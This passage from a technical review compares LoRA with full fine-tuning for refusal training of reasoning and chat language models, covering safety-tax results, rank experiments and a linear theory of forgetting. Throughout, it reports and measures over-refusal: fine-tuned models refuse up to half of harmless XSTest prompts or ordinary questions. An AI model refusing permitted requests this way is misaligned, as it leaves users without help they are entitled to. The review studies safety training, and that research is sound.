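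These accuracy figures count a refusal as a wrong answer, so part of the tax may be over-refusal. Two later studies support this. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, note that fully fine-tuned models often refuse ordinary programming problems. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained the smaller s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal and found that it refused about half of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones. It often repeated the one-line thought from its training data, which they believe also explains why its answers to mathematics problems no longer resembled the original model's. The model may therefore still have much of the ability it appears to have lost.

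### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the DeepSeek models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal. They used versions of Qwen with 7 and 14 billion weights that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. A later revision of the paper adds a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

The safety test used about 310 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, and the classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B judged whether each answer was safe. The paper defines its safety score as the share of answers that were harmful, but this is apparently a mistake, because higher scores in its plots mean safer models. The ability tests were AIME 2024, GPQA and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The models wrote eight answers to each question, and accuracy is the average share of correct answers.

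Unless stated otherwise, LoRA had rank 1 and changed only the feed-forward matrices. The results appear as plots of accuracy against safety, with a point for every epoch:

- The original models reasoned well but were unsafe.
- Full fine-tuning made them safe but less accurate.
- With LoRA, the best 7-billion-weight checkpoints were more accurate than the original on every task. Their safety scores were about 0.03 below those of full fine-tuning.
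- The 14-billion-weight model lost a little accuracy on every task with LoRA and was about as safe as after full fine-tuning.

Safety scores on BeaverTails, added in the later revision, show the same pattern.

The apparent gains on the 7-billion-weight model are best read as no measurable loss. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so eight answers to each give 240 answers and a standard error of up to 3.2 points. The best of ten equally good checkpoints would beat their average by about 1.5 standard errors, or up to 5 points, through luck alone. The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning is harder to attribute to chance, because it appears in mathematics, science and programming and on models of different sizes.

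### Whether the training was comparable

The researchers trained for 10 epochs with LoRA and 5 with full fine-tuning. For the 7-billion-weight model, the reported batch sizes suggest that each update used 4 examples with LoRA and 8 with full fine-tuning. With 1,000 training examples, LoRA would have made 2,500 updates, four times the 625 in full fine-tuning.

This imbalance matters less than it would in a comparison of final models because the plots show every epoch. If full fine-tuning had reached a good balance of safety and accuracy at the end of an early epoch, the plot would show it. LoRA also kept its accuracy despite longer training, so it did not benefit from stopping sooner.

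However, the plots do not show what happened before the end of the first epoch, by which point full fine-tuning had made about 125 updates, possibly far more than refusal requires. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on 10 DirectRefusal examples, its average safety score rose from 38.3% to 89.3%, compared with 99.5% after training on 1,000. In another experiment, increasing the number of training examples from 100 to 600 lowered reasoning accuracy from 56.6% to 16.4%. Most of the safety gain seems to come before much of the damage to reasoning, so a fully fine-tuned model saved after 20 or 50 updates might perform much better.

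Another weakness is that Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same learning rate, 0.00005, for both methods. Thinking Machines' rule of thumb is that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, so the shared rate was probably low for LoRA, too high for full fine-tuning, or both. LoRA still learned to refuse, but the comparison does not show how much reasoning full fine-tuning would preserve at lower rates, such as 0.00001 or 0.000005.

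The experiment therefore shows that LoRA can teach these models to refuse with little loss of reasoning ability, but it gives weaker evidence that full fine-tuning cannot.

### Results with other LoRA settings

In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) also trained DeepSeek's distilled models on DirectRefusal with LoRA, using rank 32 and changing only the query and value matrices in the attention layers. The reasoning score is the average of the scores on AIME 2024, GPQA, MATH500 and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Each cell gives the figure before and after training.

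| Model | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT | Reasoning | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 82.1%, 82.8% | 53.8%, 52.9% | 0.0%, 8.4% |
| 7 billion | 63.6%, 33.6% | 69.2%, 67.6% | 1.2%, 43.6% |
| 8 billion | 54.0%, 0.6% | 67.7%, 62.9% | 0.4%, 50.0% |

The 7-billion-weight model kept most of its reasoning ability but still complied with a third of the harmful requests. The 8-billion-weight model became safe but lost almost 5 points of reasoning accuracy overall and 7.5 on AIME 2024. LoRA therefore does not automatically avoid the safety tax, and the choice of matrices or rank may matter a good deal. The results include no fully fine-tuned version of either model, so they cannot show whether LoRA reduced the tax.

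LoRA also did not prevent over-refusal. The 8-billion-weight model refused half of the harmless XSTest prompts, about the same share as the fully fine-tuned s1.1-7B. Mathematics problems look nothing like requests for help with a crime, so a model can keep its AIME score while becoming much less useful for questions about medicines or computer security. Over-refusal fell when Lee, Park and colleagues trained the same model with LoRA on safe answers it had written itself. It then refused only 1.6% of the harmless prompts and kept its reasoning score at 67.6%, but it still gave harmful answers to 26.5% of the StrongREJECT requests.

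Xie and colleagues compared both training methods and both kinds of data. They had s1.1-7B rewrite DirectRefusal's thoughts and refusals in its own words, then trained it on the result. Their reasoning average covers GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their safety average covers three sets of harmful requests.

| Training of s1.1-7B | Reasoning | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
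| None | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| QLoRA, DirectRefusal | 58.0% | 38.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, rewritten data | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| QLoRA, rewritten data | 59.2% | 98.7% |

On the original data, QLoRA preserved reasoning only because the model learned nothing about refusal. Its scores on all three safety tests were identical to the untrained model's. The learning rate of 0.00001 was low for QLoRA, but that can't fully explain the result, because the same settings worked very well on the rewritten data. There may also have been an error in that run.

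The best independent evidence for QLoRA comes from training on the rewritten data. The QLoRA model beat the fully fine-tuned one by 10.5 points on reasoning and was slightly safer on average, so it did not gain reasoning ability by giving up safety. But full fine-tuning used a learning rate five times as high, and a fair test would probably give full fine-tuning the lower rate. Rewriting the data also recovered 30 of the 39 points that full fine-tuning had lost, which shows that much of the safety tax comes from the unfamiliar wording of the training data rather than from unfreezing the weights.

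*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* reports that applying LoRA to only a few layers restored safety in four reasoning models without harming their reasoning. It argues that reasoning training hides a model's earlier safety behavior instead of erasing it. If so, a model has little new to learn from refusal training, which would explain why 10 examples can be nearly enough.

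### How small the update can be

Xue and Mirzasoleiman varied three features of LoRA on the 14-billion-weight model to find the smallest change that works.

Reasoning accuracy generally fell as the rank increased, though only slightly between ranks 1 and 8. Safety also fell between ranks 4 and 64, but full fine-tuning was safer than rank 64. Rank 1 gave the best tradeoff between safety and reasoning on AIME 2024 and nearly the best on GPQA. The researchers suspect that intermediate ranks are harder to optimize. Their settings may also have contributed. They kept α at 16, so the multiplier α/r fell from 16 at rank 1 to 0.25 at rank 64. Having more directions partly makes up for a smaller multiplier, but they did not tune the learning rate for each rank.

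**Matrices.** Adding LoRA to the attention part made little difference. In Qwen models, the feed-forward part has three matrices and computes

W_down [g(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)],

where g is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies matching entries of two vectors. LoRA on W_up alone did about as well as LoRA on all three matrices, and better on the programming tests. Changing only W_gate or only W_down worked less well. The researchers leave the reason open.

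**Layers.** The model has 48 layers, and the researchers tried changing W_up in 16 of them at a time. Changing layers 17 to 32 gave the best results, matching LoRA on all layers for AIME 2024 and GPQA and doing slightly worse on programming. Changing layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40 was noticeably worse, although both ranges overlap with 17 to 32.

The smallest successful version trains about 303,000 weights, or 0.002% of the model. It applies a rank-1 update to W_up in 16 layers. In this model, W_up turns 5,120 numbers into 13,824, so the update needs 5,120 + 13,824 = 18,944 trainable weights per layer.

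A rank-1 update can be enough if refusal depends on one question, such as whether a request is harmful. The update to W_up adds b(a · x) to the matrix's output. If a · x is large for harmful requests and near zero for mathematics problems, the update will cause refusals of harmful requests and barely affect answers to mathematics problems. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite earlier work which found that a single direction in a model's activations, often in the middle layers, can control refusal.

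### The stable rank of full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning made a much more complicated change. The rank of a matrix counts all its independent directions, however weak, so nearly any update to every weight has full rank. Stable rank gives weak directions less importance. If the singular values of an update M are σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, then

stable rank = ‖M‖² / σ₁² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²,

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. An update with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has rank 101, but its stable rank is (100 + 100)/100 = 2.

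In full fine-tuning of the 14-billion-weight model, the update's stable rank was about 40 to 100 in most layers. The strongest direction in those layers therefore accounted for only about 1% to 2.5% of the update's squared size, even though one direction is enough to teach refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman conclude that full fine-tuning makes many unnecessary changes, and that these interfere with reasoning.

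The first part of this conclusion is well supported, but a high stable rank does not show that the extra directions reduce reasoning ability. They could be mostly harmless noise, and the loss could come from a few strong directions that make the model refuse too readily. A direct test would keep only the strongest directions of the full update and check whether reasoning recovers while the model stays safe.

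### A linear model of forgetting

The later revision of the paper adds a mathematical account of why extra directions could cause forgetting. It replaces the language model with a single weight matrix W, which turns an input vector x into the prediction xᵀW. This simplified model first learns a base task, representing reasoning, and then a new task, representing refusal.

In each task, the input is x = z + ξ. The vector z carries the useful signal and lies in a subspace V, a limited set of directions. The vector ξ is noise in all the directions perpendicular to V. In each direction, the signal has variance s² and the noise has variance ν². The correct answer is zᵀΘ, where Θ is the ideal weight matrix for the task. If P is the projection onto V and I is the identity matrix, the average squared error is

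L(W) = s² ‖P(W − Θ)‖² + ν² ‖(I − P)W‖².

The first term measures errors on the signal, and the second penalizes any response to noise. Each task has its own V, s, ν, Θ and P. The theory scales both tasks so that s²‖Θ‖² has the same value C, the loss of a model that always predicts zero.

Fine-tuning starts from the ideal weights for the base task, Θ_base. The theory assumes that the signal subspaces of the two tasks are perpendicular, so the directions that matter for the base task contain only noise during training on the new task. Responding to this noise adds to the loss, so full fine-tuning, which reaches its minimum at W = Θ_new, erases everything the model learned about the base task. The base-task loss rises to at least C, as if the model had never learned the task.

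LoRA can change only r directions, and it can use each one either to learn the new task or to erase part of the base task. Two more quantities determine the result. R_new is the rank of Θ_new. The intrinsic dimension of a task is

D = ‖Θ‖² / σ₁²,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of Θ. This is the same formula as stable rank, applied to a task's ideal weights instead of an update. The theory gives two bounds:

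new-task loss ≥ C (1 − r / D_new), or zero if that is negative

base-task loss ≤ C (r − R_new) / D_base + a small term, if r ≥ R_new.

The first bound implies that LoRA cannot learn a task whose intrinsic dimension is much larger than r. The second implies that once r is large enough to learn the new task, the damage to the base task depends on the ratio of the surplus rank to the base task's intrinsic dimension. Low-rank training therefore works best when the new task is simple and the base task is complex.

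### A numerical example

Suppose Θ_base has 100 singular values equal to 1, and Θ_new has only one, equal to 10. Then D_base is 100, while D_new and R_new are both 1. Let s² = 1 and ν² = 0.01 in both tasks, so C = 100.

Learning the new direction lowers the new-task loss by 100, while erasing a base direction lowers it by only 0.01. LoRA at rank 1 therefore learns the new task and leaves the base weights unchanged. At rank 8, its seven remaining directions erase seven parts of the base task, and each erasure adds 1 to the base-task loss.

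| Training | New-task loss | Base-task loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 0 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.93 | 8 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.37 | 64 |
| Full fine-tuning, at its minimum | 0 | 101 |
| Full fine-tuning, 20 steps | 0.94 | 1.1 |
| Full fine-tuning, 1,000 steps | 0.02 | 76 |

A complex new task would give a very different result. If Θ_new also had 100 equal singular values, rank 1 could not bring the new-task loss below 99.

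The last two rows use the paper's formula for gradient descent with a learning rate of η = 0.1. Each step multiplies the remaining error in the new task's direction by 1 − 2ηs² = 0.8, but multiplies the base weights by 1 − 2ην² = 0.998. The model learns the new task in about 20 steps and takes hundreds more to forget the old one, so full fine-tuning is almost exactly as good as rank-1 LoRA if it stops after 20 steps.

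The theory's contrast between the two methods therefore holds only if full fine-tuning runs to its minimum. In this model, low rank and early stopping give the same protection, as the weaker-learning hypothesis predicts. LoRA's practical advantage is that it doesn't require finding the right time to stop training.

### The assumptions behind the theory

The most important assumption is that the two tasks use perpendicular subspaces, because low rank protects the base task only if the new task uses different directions. Suppose instead that the new task's one direction is one of the 100 base directions, and that the two tasks require unrelated outputs for it. To learn the new task, LoRA at rank 1 must replace a base weight vector of length 1 with one of length 10. The base-task loss then rises by 10² + 1² = 101, as much as after full fine-tuning in the original example.

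Refusal and mathematics may nearly meet this condition, because few mathematics problems look harmful. Refusal and medical advice probably do not, since a model has to recognize drugs and doses for both. This fits the results for LoRA on DirectRefusal, which often preserved mathematics scores but caused many refusals on XSTest.

The theory also assumes that the signal is much stronger than the noise. Otherwise, LoRA might use its few directions to erase the base task before learning the new one. Finally, the theory assumes unlimited data and a single linear layer, whereas a real model has many layers with nonlinear functions between them.

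The theory's predictions only partly match the rank experiment. Reasoning got worse as rank increased, as predicted. But the theory also predicts that a higher rank never makes the new task, in this case safety, harder to learn, and safety fell between ranks 4 and 64.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also measured how far the updates overlap with the original weights. One of their measures is

‖WᵀΔW‖ / (‖W‖ ‖ΔW‖),

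which is zero if the update ΔW writes only to directions that W does not use. LoRA updates overlapped less than full fine-tuning updates in most parts of the model, though sometimes only slightly. To test whether less overlap helps, the researchers removed the part of each LoRA update that lay along the 64 strongest input or output directions of the original matrix, then enlarged the rest to restore safety. This improved the best results on AIME 2024 and GPQA, helped slightly on MBPP and hurt slightly on HumanEval. A penalty on overlap during training made little difference.

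Low overlap can be a bad sign, since Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgot more when it added strong output directions unlike any in the original matrix. Perhaps new directions do damage only when ordinary text activates them, not just harmful requests. Measuring a · x on both kinds of text would test this more directly than comparing the update with the original weights.

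## Low-rank refusal training on chat models, and a conflicting result

Two studies conflict on whether LoRA also protects ordinary chat models. Mou, Zhou and colleagues found that it does on four models with 7 to 14 billion weights (*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, 2025). Xue and Mirzasoleiman, who had good results with LoRA on reasoning models, found no such benefit on a chat model with 1.5 billion weights.

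### Refusal training and DPO on Qwen2.5-7B

Mou and colleagues trained the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMA3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get around a model's refusals. Each prompt came with a safe answer, mostly written by GPT-4, and an unsafe one. Refusal training used only the safe answers and ran for three epochs, while DPO used both answers and ran for one epoch. They tried both methods with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at rank 8. They also tried full fine-tuning on a mixture of the safety data and 12,000 general examples.

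The safety columns below show how often the classifier Llama Guard 2 judged an answer to a new jailbreak prompt to be unsafe. MT-Bench consists of 80 conversations that GPT-4o scores out of 10.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Unsafe, SG-Bench | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.05% | 36.63% | 7.65 | 70.43% | 71.2% | 80.94% |
| Refusal, full | 0.05% | 0.08% | 6.64 | 67.22% | 60.4% | 79.69% |
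| Refusal, full, mixed data | 16.25% | 2.26% | 6.80 | 68.84% | 61.4% | 79.94% |
| Refusal, LoRA | 7.80% | 0.85% | 7.64 | 69.47% | 70.2% | 81.16% |
| DPO, full | 15.95% | 1.40% | 7.64 | 69.98% | 66.4% | 80.55% |
| DPO, full, mixed data | 29.95% | 10.46% | 7.66 | 70.50% | 69.2% | 82.56% |
| DPO, LoRA | 29.40% | 15.11% | 7.71 | 70.20% | 71.6% | 81.52% |

Refusal training that updated all the weights almost eliminated unsafe answers but lowered the model's MATH-500 score by 10.8 points. Training with LoRA lowered the score by one point, which is within the test's standard error of about two points.

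The fully fine-tuned model was safer, however. The WildJailbreak percentages are all multiples of 0.05, so the test probably used 2,000 harmful prompts. That would mean the LoRA model gave about 156 unsafe answers and the fully fine-tuned model gave 1. Full fine-tuning may have done most of its damage to the model's ability while removing the last few percent of unsafe answers. Mou and colleagues report only the end of each run, so nobody can check how much ability the fully fine-tuned model still had when its unsafe rate was 7.80%, the LoRA model's final rate.

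The learning rates were better chosen than in most of the earlier comparisons. LoRA's rate was 0.00001, ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, the ratio Thinking Machines found to work best. The researchers say higher rates made full fine-tuning forget too much and lower ones made LoRA learn too slowly, but they publish no results from those trials.

LoRA did better in every column than full refusal training on mixed data, so the two recipes can be ranked without matching. But they differ in data as well as method. The 12,000 general examples contain answers by GPT-4, and training Qwen to imitate another model's style may have reduced its mathematical ability.

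With DPO, LoRA reduced harm much less than full fine-tuning did. LoRA lowered the WildJailbreak rate by 27% for Qwen, 39% for LLaMA and 29% for Mistral, while full fine-tuning lowered it by 60%, 65% and almost 100%. The LoRA models kept nearly all their ability, as the weaker-learning hypothesis predicts, because they had learned less. Full DPO on mixed data gave Qwen almost the same WildJailbreak rate as DPO with LoRA, and a lower rate on SG-Bench. Compared with that model, the LoRA model scored slightly higher on MATH-500 and slightly lower on MMLU and HumanEval, so it had no consistent advantage.

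### Comparisons at similar safety

The strongest evidence for LoRA comes from LLaMA3.1-8B. Refusal training lowered its rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 18.30% to 0.45% with LoRA and to 0.05% with full fine-tuning, a difference of about eight answers in 2,000. The LoRA model scored 45.6% on MATH-500 and the fully fine-tuned one 32.6%. But an unsafe-answer rate near zero can hardly fall further with more training, so the fully fine-tuned model could have dropped below 0.45% long before the end of its run.

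A second experiment avoids this problem. Mou and colleagues divided the 15 types of jailbreak in the training data into three groups and added one group per round, as a developer might after each search for new attacks. They compared full DPO with LoRA refusal training. Several of the resulting models were about equally safe:

| Model, method and round | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Unsafe, SG-Bench | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 |
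|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, full DPO, first | 33.45% | 28.64% | 7.84 | 70.15% | 70.2% |
| Qwen, LoRA refusal, first | 32.55% | 25.03% | 7.90 | 70.18% | 71.2% |
| Qwen, full DPO, second | 22.90% | 4.57% | 7.91 | 70.17% | 69.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA refusal, second | 21.70% | 5.06% | 7.65 | 70.00% | 70.4% |
| LLaMA, full DPO, second | 10.70% | 3.21% | 7.48 | 52.87% | 45.2% |
| LLaMA, LoRA refusal, first | 10.80% | 4.18% | 7.39 | 54.06% | 45.8% |

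At similar levels of safety, the two methods differ by at most 1.2 points on MMLU and MATH-500, and neither has lost much capability. A larger gap appears only after the third round, when LLaMA had an MMLU score of 53.70% and a WildJailbreak rate of 1.50% with LoRA, compared with 44.65% and 8.65% with full DPO. The comparison is imperfect because the training objectives differ, but it suggests that full fine-tuning can make a chat model moderately safer with almost no loss of capability, and that LoRA's advantage appears when developers push for very low jailbreak rates.

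### The fall in LLaMA's MMLU score

Full refusal training lowered LLaMA's MMLU score from 54.48% to 9.34%. Guessing would score about 25%, so lost knowledge cannot be the whole explanation.

The scoring rule offers another. Mou and colleagues asked for a letter and counted an answer as correct only if it started with the right one. The score is therefore

share of answers that start with a letter × accuracy of those answers.

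If the model guessed whenever it gave a letter, an accuracy of 9.34% implies that 37% of its answers began with one. If it kept its original accuracy of 54.48% on those answers, the share was 17%. Either way, most answers (63% to 83%) did not begin with a letter. The researchers inspected some output by hand and found that LLaMA and Mistral often refused harmless instructions, but they give no count.

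The other tests help to show how much knowledge remained.

| Model and training | MMLU | MT-Bench | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, none | 54.48% | 7.43 | 45.8% | 68.63% |
| LLaMA, full DPO | 11.83% | 7.37 | 45.8% | 67.40% |
| LLaMA, full refusal | 9.34% | 6.06 | 32.6% | 66.28% |
| LLaMA, full refusal, mixed data | 63.41% | 7.10 | 42.0% | 64.63% |
| LLaMA, LoRA refusal | 53.49% | 7.31 | 45.6% | 68.40% |
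| Mistral, none | 56.81% | 6.55 | 10.0% | 40.24% |
| Mistral, full refusal | 6.25% | 3.08 | 0.4% | 38.96% |
| Mistral, LoRA refusal | 53.36% | 6.20 | 12.6% | 40.21% |

Full DPO lowered LLaMA's MMLU score almost as far as refusal training did, yet the model kept its scores for conversation, mathematics and programming. It is hard to see how a model could lose most of its academic knowledge and still keep those scores, so nearly all of this fall must come from how the model answered. Not every failure was a refusal. In the one example that Mou and colleagues print, the DPO model answers a harmless multiple-choice question, but wrongly and in the wrong format.

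LLaMA's score after full refusal training is harder to interpret, because its mathematics and conversation scores fell too. The model may have lost some ability, or it may also have refused some of those questions. Mistral scored close to zero on mathematics, but its programming score hardly changed, so it evidently had not lost all its knowledge. Perhaps requests to complete code are too unlike the training prompts to trigger a refusal.

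Adding general data raised LLaMA's MMLU score to 63.41%, nine points above the original model's. Many of the general examples come from FLAN, a collection that includes multiple-choice tasks, so they probably taught the model to answer in the required format. If so, the original LLaMA must also have been losing points for the format of its answers.

The exact division between lost knowledge and refusals is unknown, but comparing the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters would settle it. Mou and colleagues could also have measured over-refusal directly with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, but they report no score for them. LoRA helps either way, because a chat model that refuses ordinary questions is of little use.

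### The orthogonality explanation

Mou and colleagues found that LoRA's updates were larger than those of full fine-tuning in most layers, although they had expected LoRA to preserve ability by changing the weights less. They argue that the direction of the updates, rather than their size, protects the model.

The singular value decompositions of the original matrix and the update are

W₀ = U₀Σ₀V₀ᵀ and ΔW = U_ΔΣ_ΔV_Δᵀ.

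The columns of V₀ and V_Δ are the input directions of the two matrices, ordered from strongest to weakest. The researchers took the eight strongest directions from each and computed V_ΔᵀV₀. Each entry is the cosine of the angle between a direction from one set and a direction from the other. The largest entry was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

Suppose the two sets are exactly perpendicular, and split an input into a part x₀ along the original directions and a part x_Δ along the new ones. Then

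(W₀ + ΔW)(x₀ + x_Δ) = W₀x₀ + ΔWx_Δ,

because each matrix ignores the other's part. The update would add refusals and leave everything else alone.

This argument assumes that W₀ maps x_Δ to zero, which is unrealistic because a typical weight matrix responds at least a little to every direction. LLaMA3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so an update perpendicular to the strongest eight directions can still interfere with thousands of others. The term ΔWx_Δ also passes into later layers, so it is harmless only if the activations from ordinary text have little component along the new directions.

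The researchers also compared each trained model's activations with the original model's on 400 harmless and jailbreak prompts, which bears more directly on this last point. LoRA refusal training shifted the activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts, and more on jailbreaks. Selective refusal should produce this pattern. But a fully fine-tuned model that refuses harmless requests must process them differently from the original, so its larger shift on harmless prompts may just be another sign of over-refusal and not its cause.

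### Cause or by-product

LoRA's cosines of "below 0.1" are close to what an update with no special relation to the original weights would give. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64, or 0.016. Mou and colleagues report the highest values across all the matrices in a model, and with 64 cosines for each of roughly 200 matrices, the largest would be about 0.06 by chance. The study includes no random baseline.

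LoRA also starts from random input directions. If G is the gradient for a weight matrix and η the learning rate, Shuttleworth and colleagues show that the first step of plain gradient descent is

ΔW = −ηG for full fine-tuning, and

ΔW = −η(α/r)² G A₀ᵀA₀ for LoRA,

where A₀ is the random starting value of A. Each row of G is a combination of the activations that entered the matrix, so full fine-tuning naturally changes the directions that text already uses. The factor A₀ᵀA₀ replaces these with combinations of A₀'s random rows. Training can move A later, but *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) notes that B plays the dominant role in what LoRA learns. The near-orthogonality may therefore exist before the model has seen a single refusal.

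It could also explain why LoRA's updates are larger. A typical activation has only a small component along a random direction, so the update must be big to have much effect.

Random starting values do not seem to fully explain how similar an update is to LLaMA's main directions. Mou and colleagues also trained LoRA on 4,000 examples each from finance and programming. These updates were more similar to the main directions than the safety update was, and they reduced general ability more. All three updates were low-rank and started from random values, so the task must matter too. Three tasks are too few to show that the difference in similarity caused the difference in ability.

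Low-rank updates might protect a model by being orthogonal to its weights' main directions, but attempts to show this have had weak results. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman forced LoRA updates further from these directions in a reasoning model, the gains were small and uneven. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that intruder dimensions make LoRA forget, and they point out that adding a strong random direction to a matrix is enough to create one. New directions therefore appear both where LoRA preserves ability and where it does damage, so orthogonality alone cannot explain the protection.

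The broader claim that safety occupies a subspace of its own is also doubtful. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) identified the strongest directions in the weight changes that safety training made to five Llama and Qwen models. They then trained the models on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new update that lay along those directions. Keeping the safety directions strengthened both mathematical ability and harmful behavior more than keeping random directions did. When they removed the safety directions from an update trained on a mixture of both kinds of data, harmfulness and mathematical ability both fell.

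*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that different refusal examples push a model's weights in almost the same few directions. This is compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' findings, because other abilities can also use those few directions.

Two variants of LoRA could test whether orthogonality protects ability. PiSSA starts from the strongest directions of the original matrix, and MiLoRA starts from the weakest. If the explanation is right, a model trained with PiSSA should lose more ability than one trained with MiLoRA at the same rank and level of safety.

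### The conflicting result on Qwen2-1.5B

Xue and Mirzasoleiman fine-tuned the chat model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct for safety and found that LoRA gave no good tradeoff between safety and ability. They expected this because their theory of rank predicts that LoRA protects complex abilities better than simple ones, and they consider following instructions simpler than reasoning. In a numerical version of the theory, the range of ranks that allowed learning the new task while preserving the old one was wide when the old task had an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, narrow at 15.5, and nonexistent at 1.2.

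However, they do not measure the intrinsic dimension of instruction following, and Mou and colleagues' results fit the prediction poorly. On MT-Bench, the closest of their tests to instruction following, LoRA refusal training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.65 to 7.64 and LLaMA's from 7.43 to 7.31. Mistral's score fell more, from 6.55 to 6.20, but full fine-tuning left it at 3.08.

The experiments differ in almost every other way. Xue and Mirzasoleiman give no separate training settings for the small model, so the table lists their default settings.

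| | Mou and colleagues | Xue and Mirzasoleiman |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7 to 14 billion weights | 1.5 billion |
| LoRA rank | 8, or 16 for the largest model | 1 |
| Learning rate, LoRA | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| Learning rate, full fine-tuning | 0.000001 | 0.00005 |
| Training data | 4,000 jailbreaks with varied answers | 1,000 requests with one repeated thought |
| Safety tests | Jailbreaks | Plain harmful requests |
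| Ability tests | Conversation, knowledge, mathematics, code | Common sense, reading, inference |

A smaller model may have less capacity to learn refusal without disturbing its other behavior. Mou and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights, but they didn't test smaller ones.

Mou and colleagues report that models lose somewhat more ability at very small ranks, whereas according to the theory, the smallest rank that can learn the task is best. Differences in training strength could explain this discrepancy. Both studies set α to 16 where they state it, so LoRA's multiplier α/r is 16 at rank 1 and 2 at rank 8. Combined with the fivefold difference in learning rate, this could have made each direction in the small model change about 40 times as fast. Training that strong might well damage a model of any size.

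The repeated thought in DirectRefusal is odd training data for a chat model that does not write out its thoughts. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, rewriting this data in a reasoning model's own words greatly reduced the loss of ability.

The small model's ability tests were COPA (choosing a cause or effect), MultiRC (reading comprehension) and CB (whether a text commits its author to a claim). The public validation sets are small for COPA (100 questions) and CB (56). If the researchers used those sets, one answer on CB changes the score by 1.8 points. Refusals could also lower these scores.

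The learning rate and the data seem the most likely causes of the conflict, because each has changed the outcome in other experiments. The result on one small model is weak evidence that LoRA fails on chat models in general.

### Related results from 2026

No study from 2026 appears to repeat either experiment with the same models and data. The nearest is a side experiment in *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which trained several chat models on small sets of safe answers, using full fine-tuning and rank-1 LoRA. Full fine-tuning made the models refuse more harmful requests, but they often refused harmless ones too and lost ability. These side effects were worst in Mistral. The full fine-tuning result agrees with Mou and colleagues, but LoRA changed almost nothing.

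Sun and colleagues attribute this to rank 1's limited capacity, but their own method is evidence against that. It edits individual attention heads and neurons without training. All the edits within one block push its output in the same direction, so together they change each weight matrix by only rank 1. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the edits raised the average refusal rate on two sets of jailbreaks from 49.9% to 88.2%. Rank 1 is evidently enough to change refusal a great deal, and the LoRA models had probably learned too little.

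The same edits lowered LLaMA-2's average ability from 35.5% to 28.0%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a version of Qwen that also accepts images, similar edits raised refusals to 98.2% and lowered ability only from 76.6% to 76.0%. A low-rank change can therefore reduce ability substantially or hardly at all, depending on the model.

Over-refusal also varies a good deal between training runs. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for classifiers that label prompts as safe or unsafe. With one type of model, LoRA wrongly flagged 66.0% of harmless prompts and full fine-tuning 45.7%. When the model also had to give a reason, LoRA wrongly flagged fewer than full fine-tuning, 29.1% against 34.2%. The standard deviation was 9 to 20 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random seed. If refusals in chat models vary as much as these classifiers' errors,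 a single run of each method cannot rank them reliably.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) used LoRA at rank 8 and a learning rate of 0.0001 for safety training on models including Qwen2.5-1.5B. That learning rate is ten times the one Mou and colleagues chose, so there is still no standard recipe for such training. The paper also proposes a separate method for reducing over-refusal.

### An experiment that could settle the conflict

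Researchers could train the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat models on both safety datasets, with LoRA at ranks 1 and 8 and with full fine-tuning. Each combination would need its own learning-rate search, several random seeds and frequent checkpoints from the first few updates onward. They would then compare equally safe checkpoints on both sets of ability tests, counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

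If LoRA did worse only on the smaller model, size would explain the conflict. If it did worse only with DirectRefusal, or only at rank 1 with a high learning rate, the training recipe would explain it. If it did worse on COPA, MultiRC and CB but not on mathematics, at both sizes and with well-tuned training, that would support Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory that simple abilities are more vulnerable. If full fine-tuning matched LoRA at every level of safety, LoRA's advantage in Mou and colleagues' results would come from training the fully fine-tuned models for too long.

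## When later low-rank training brings toxicity back

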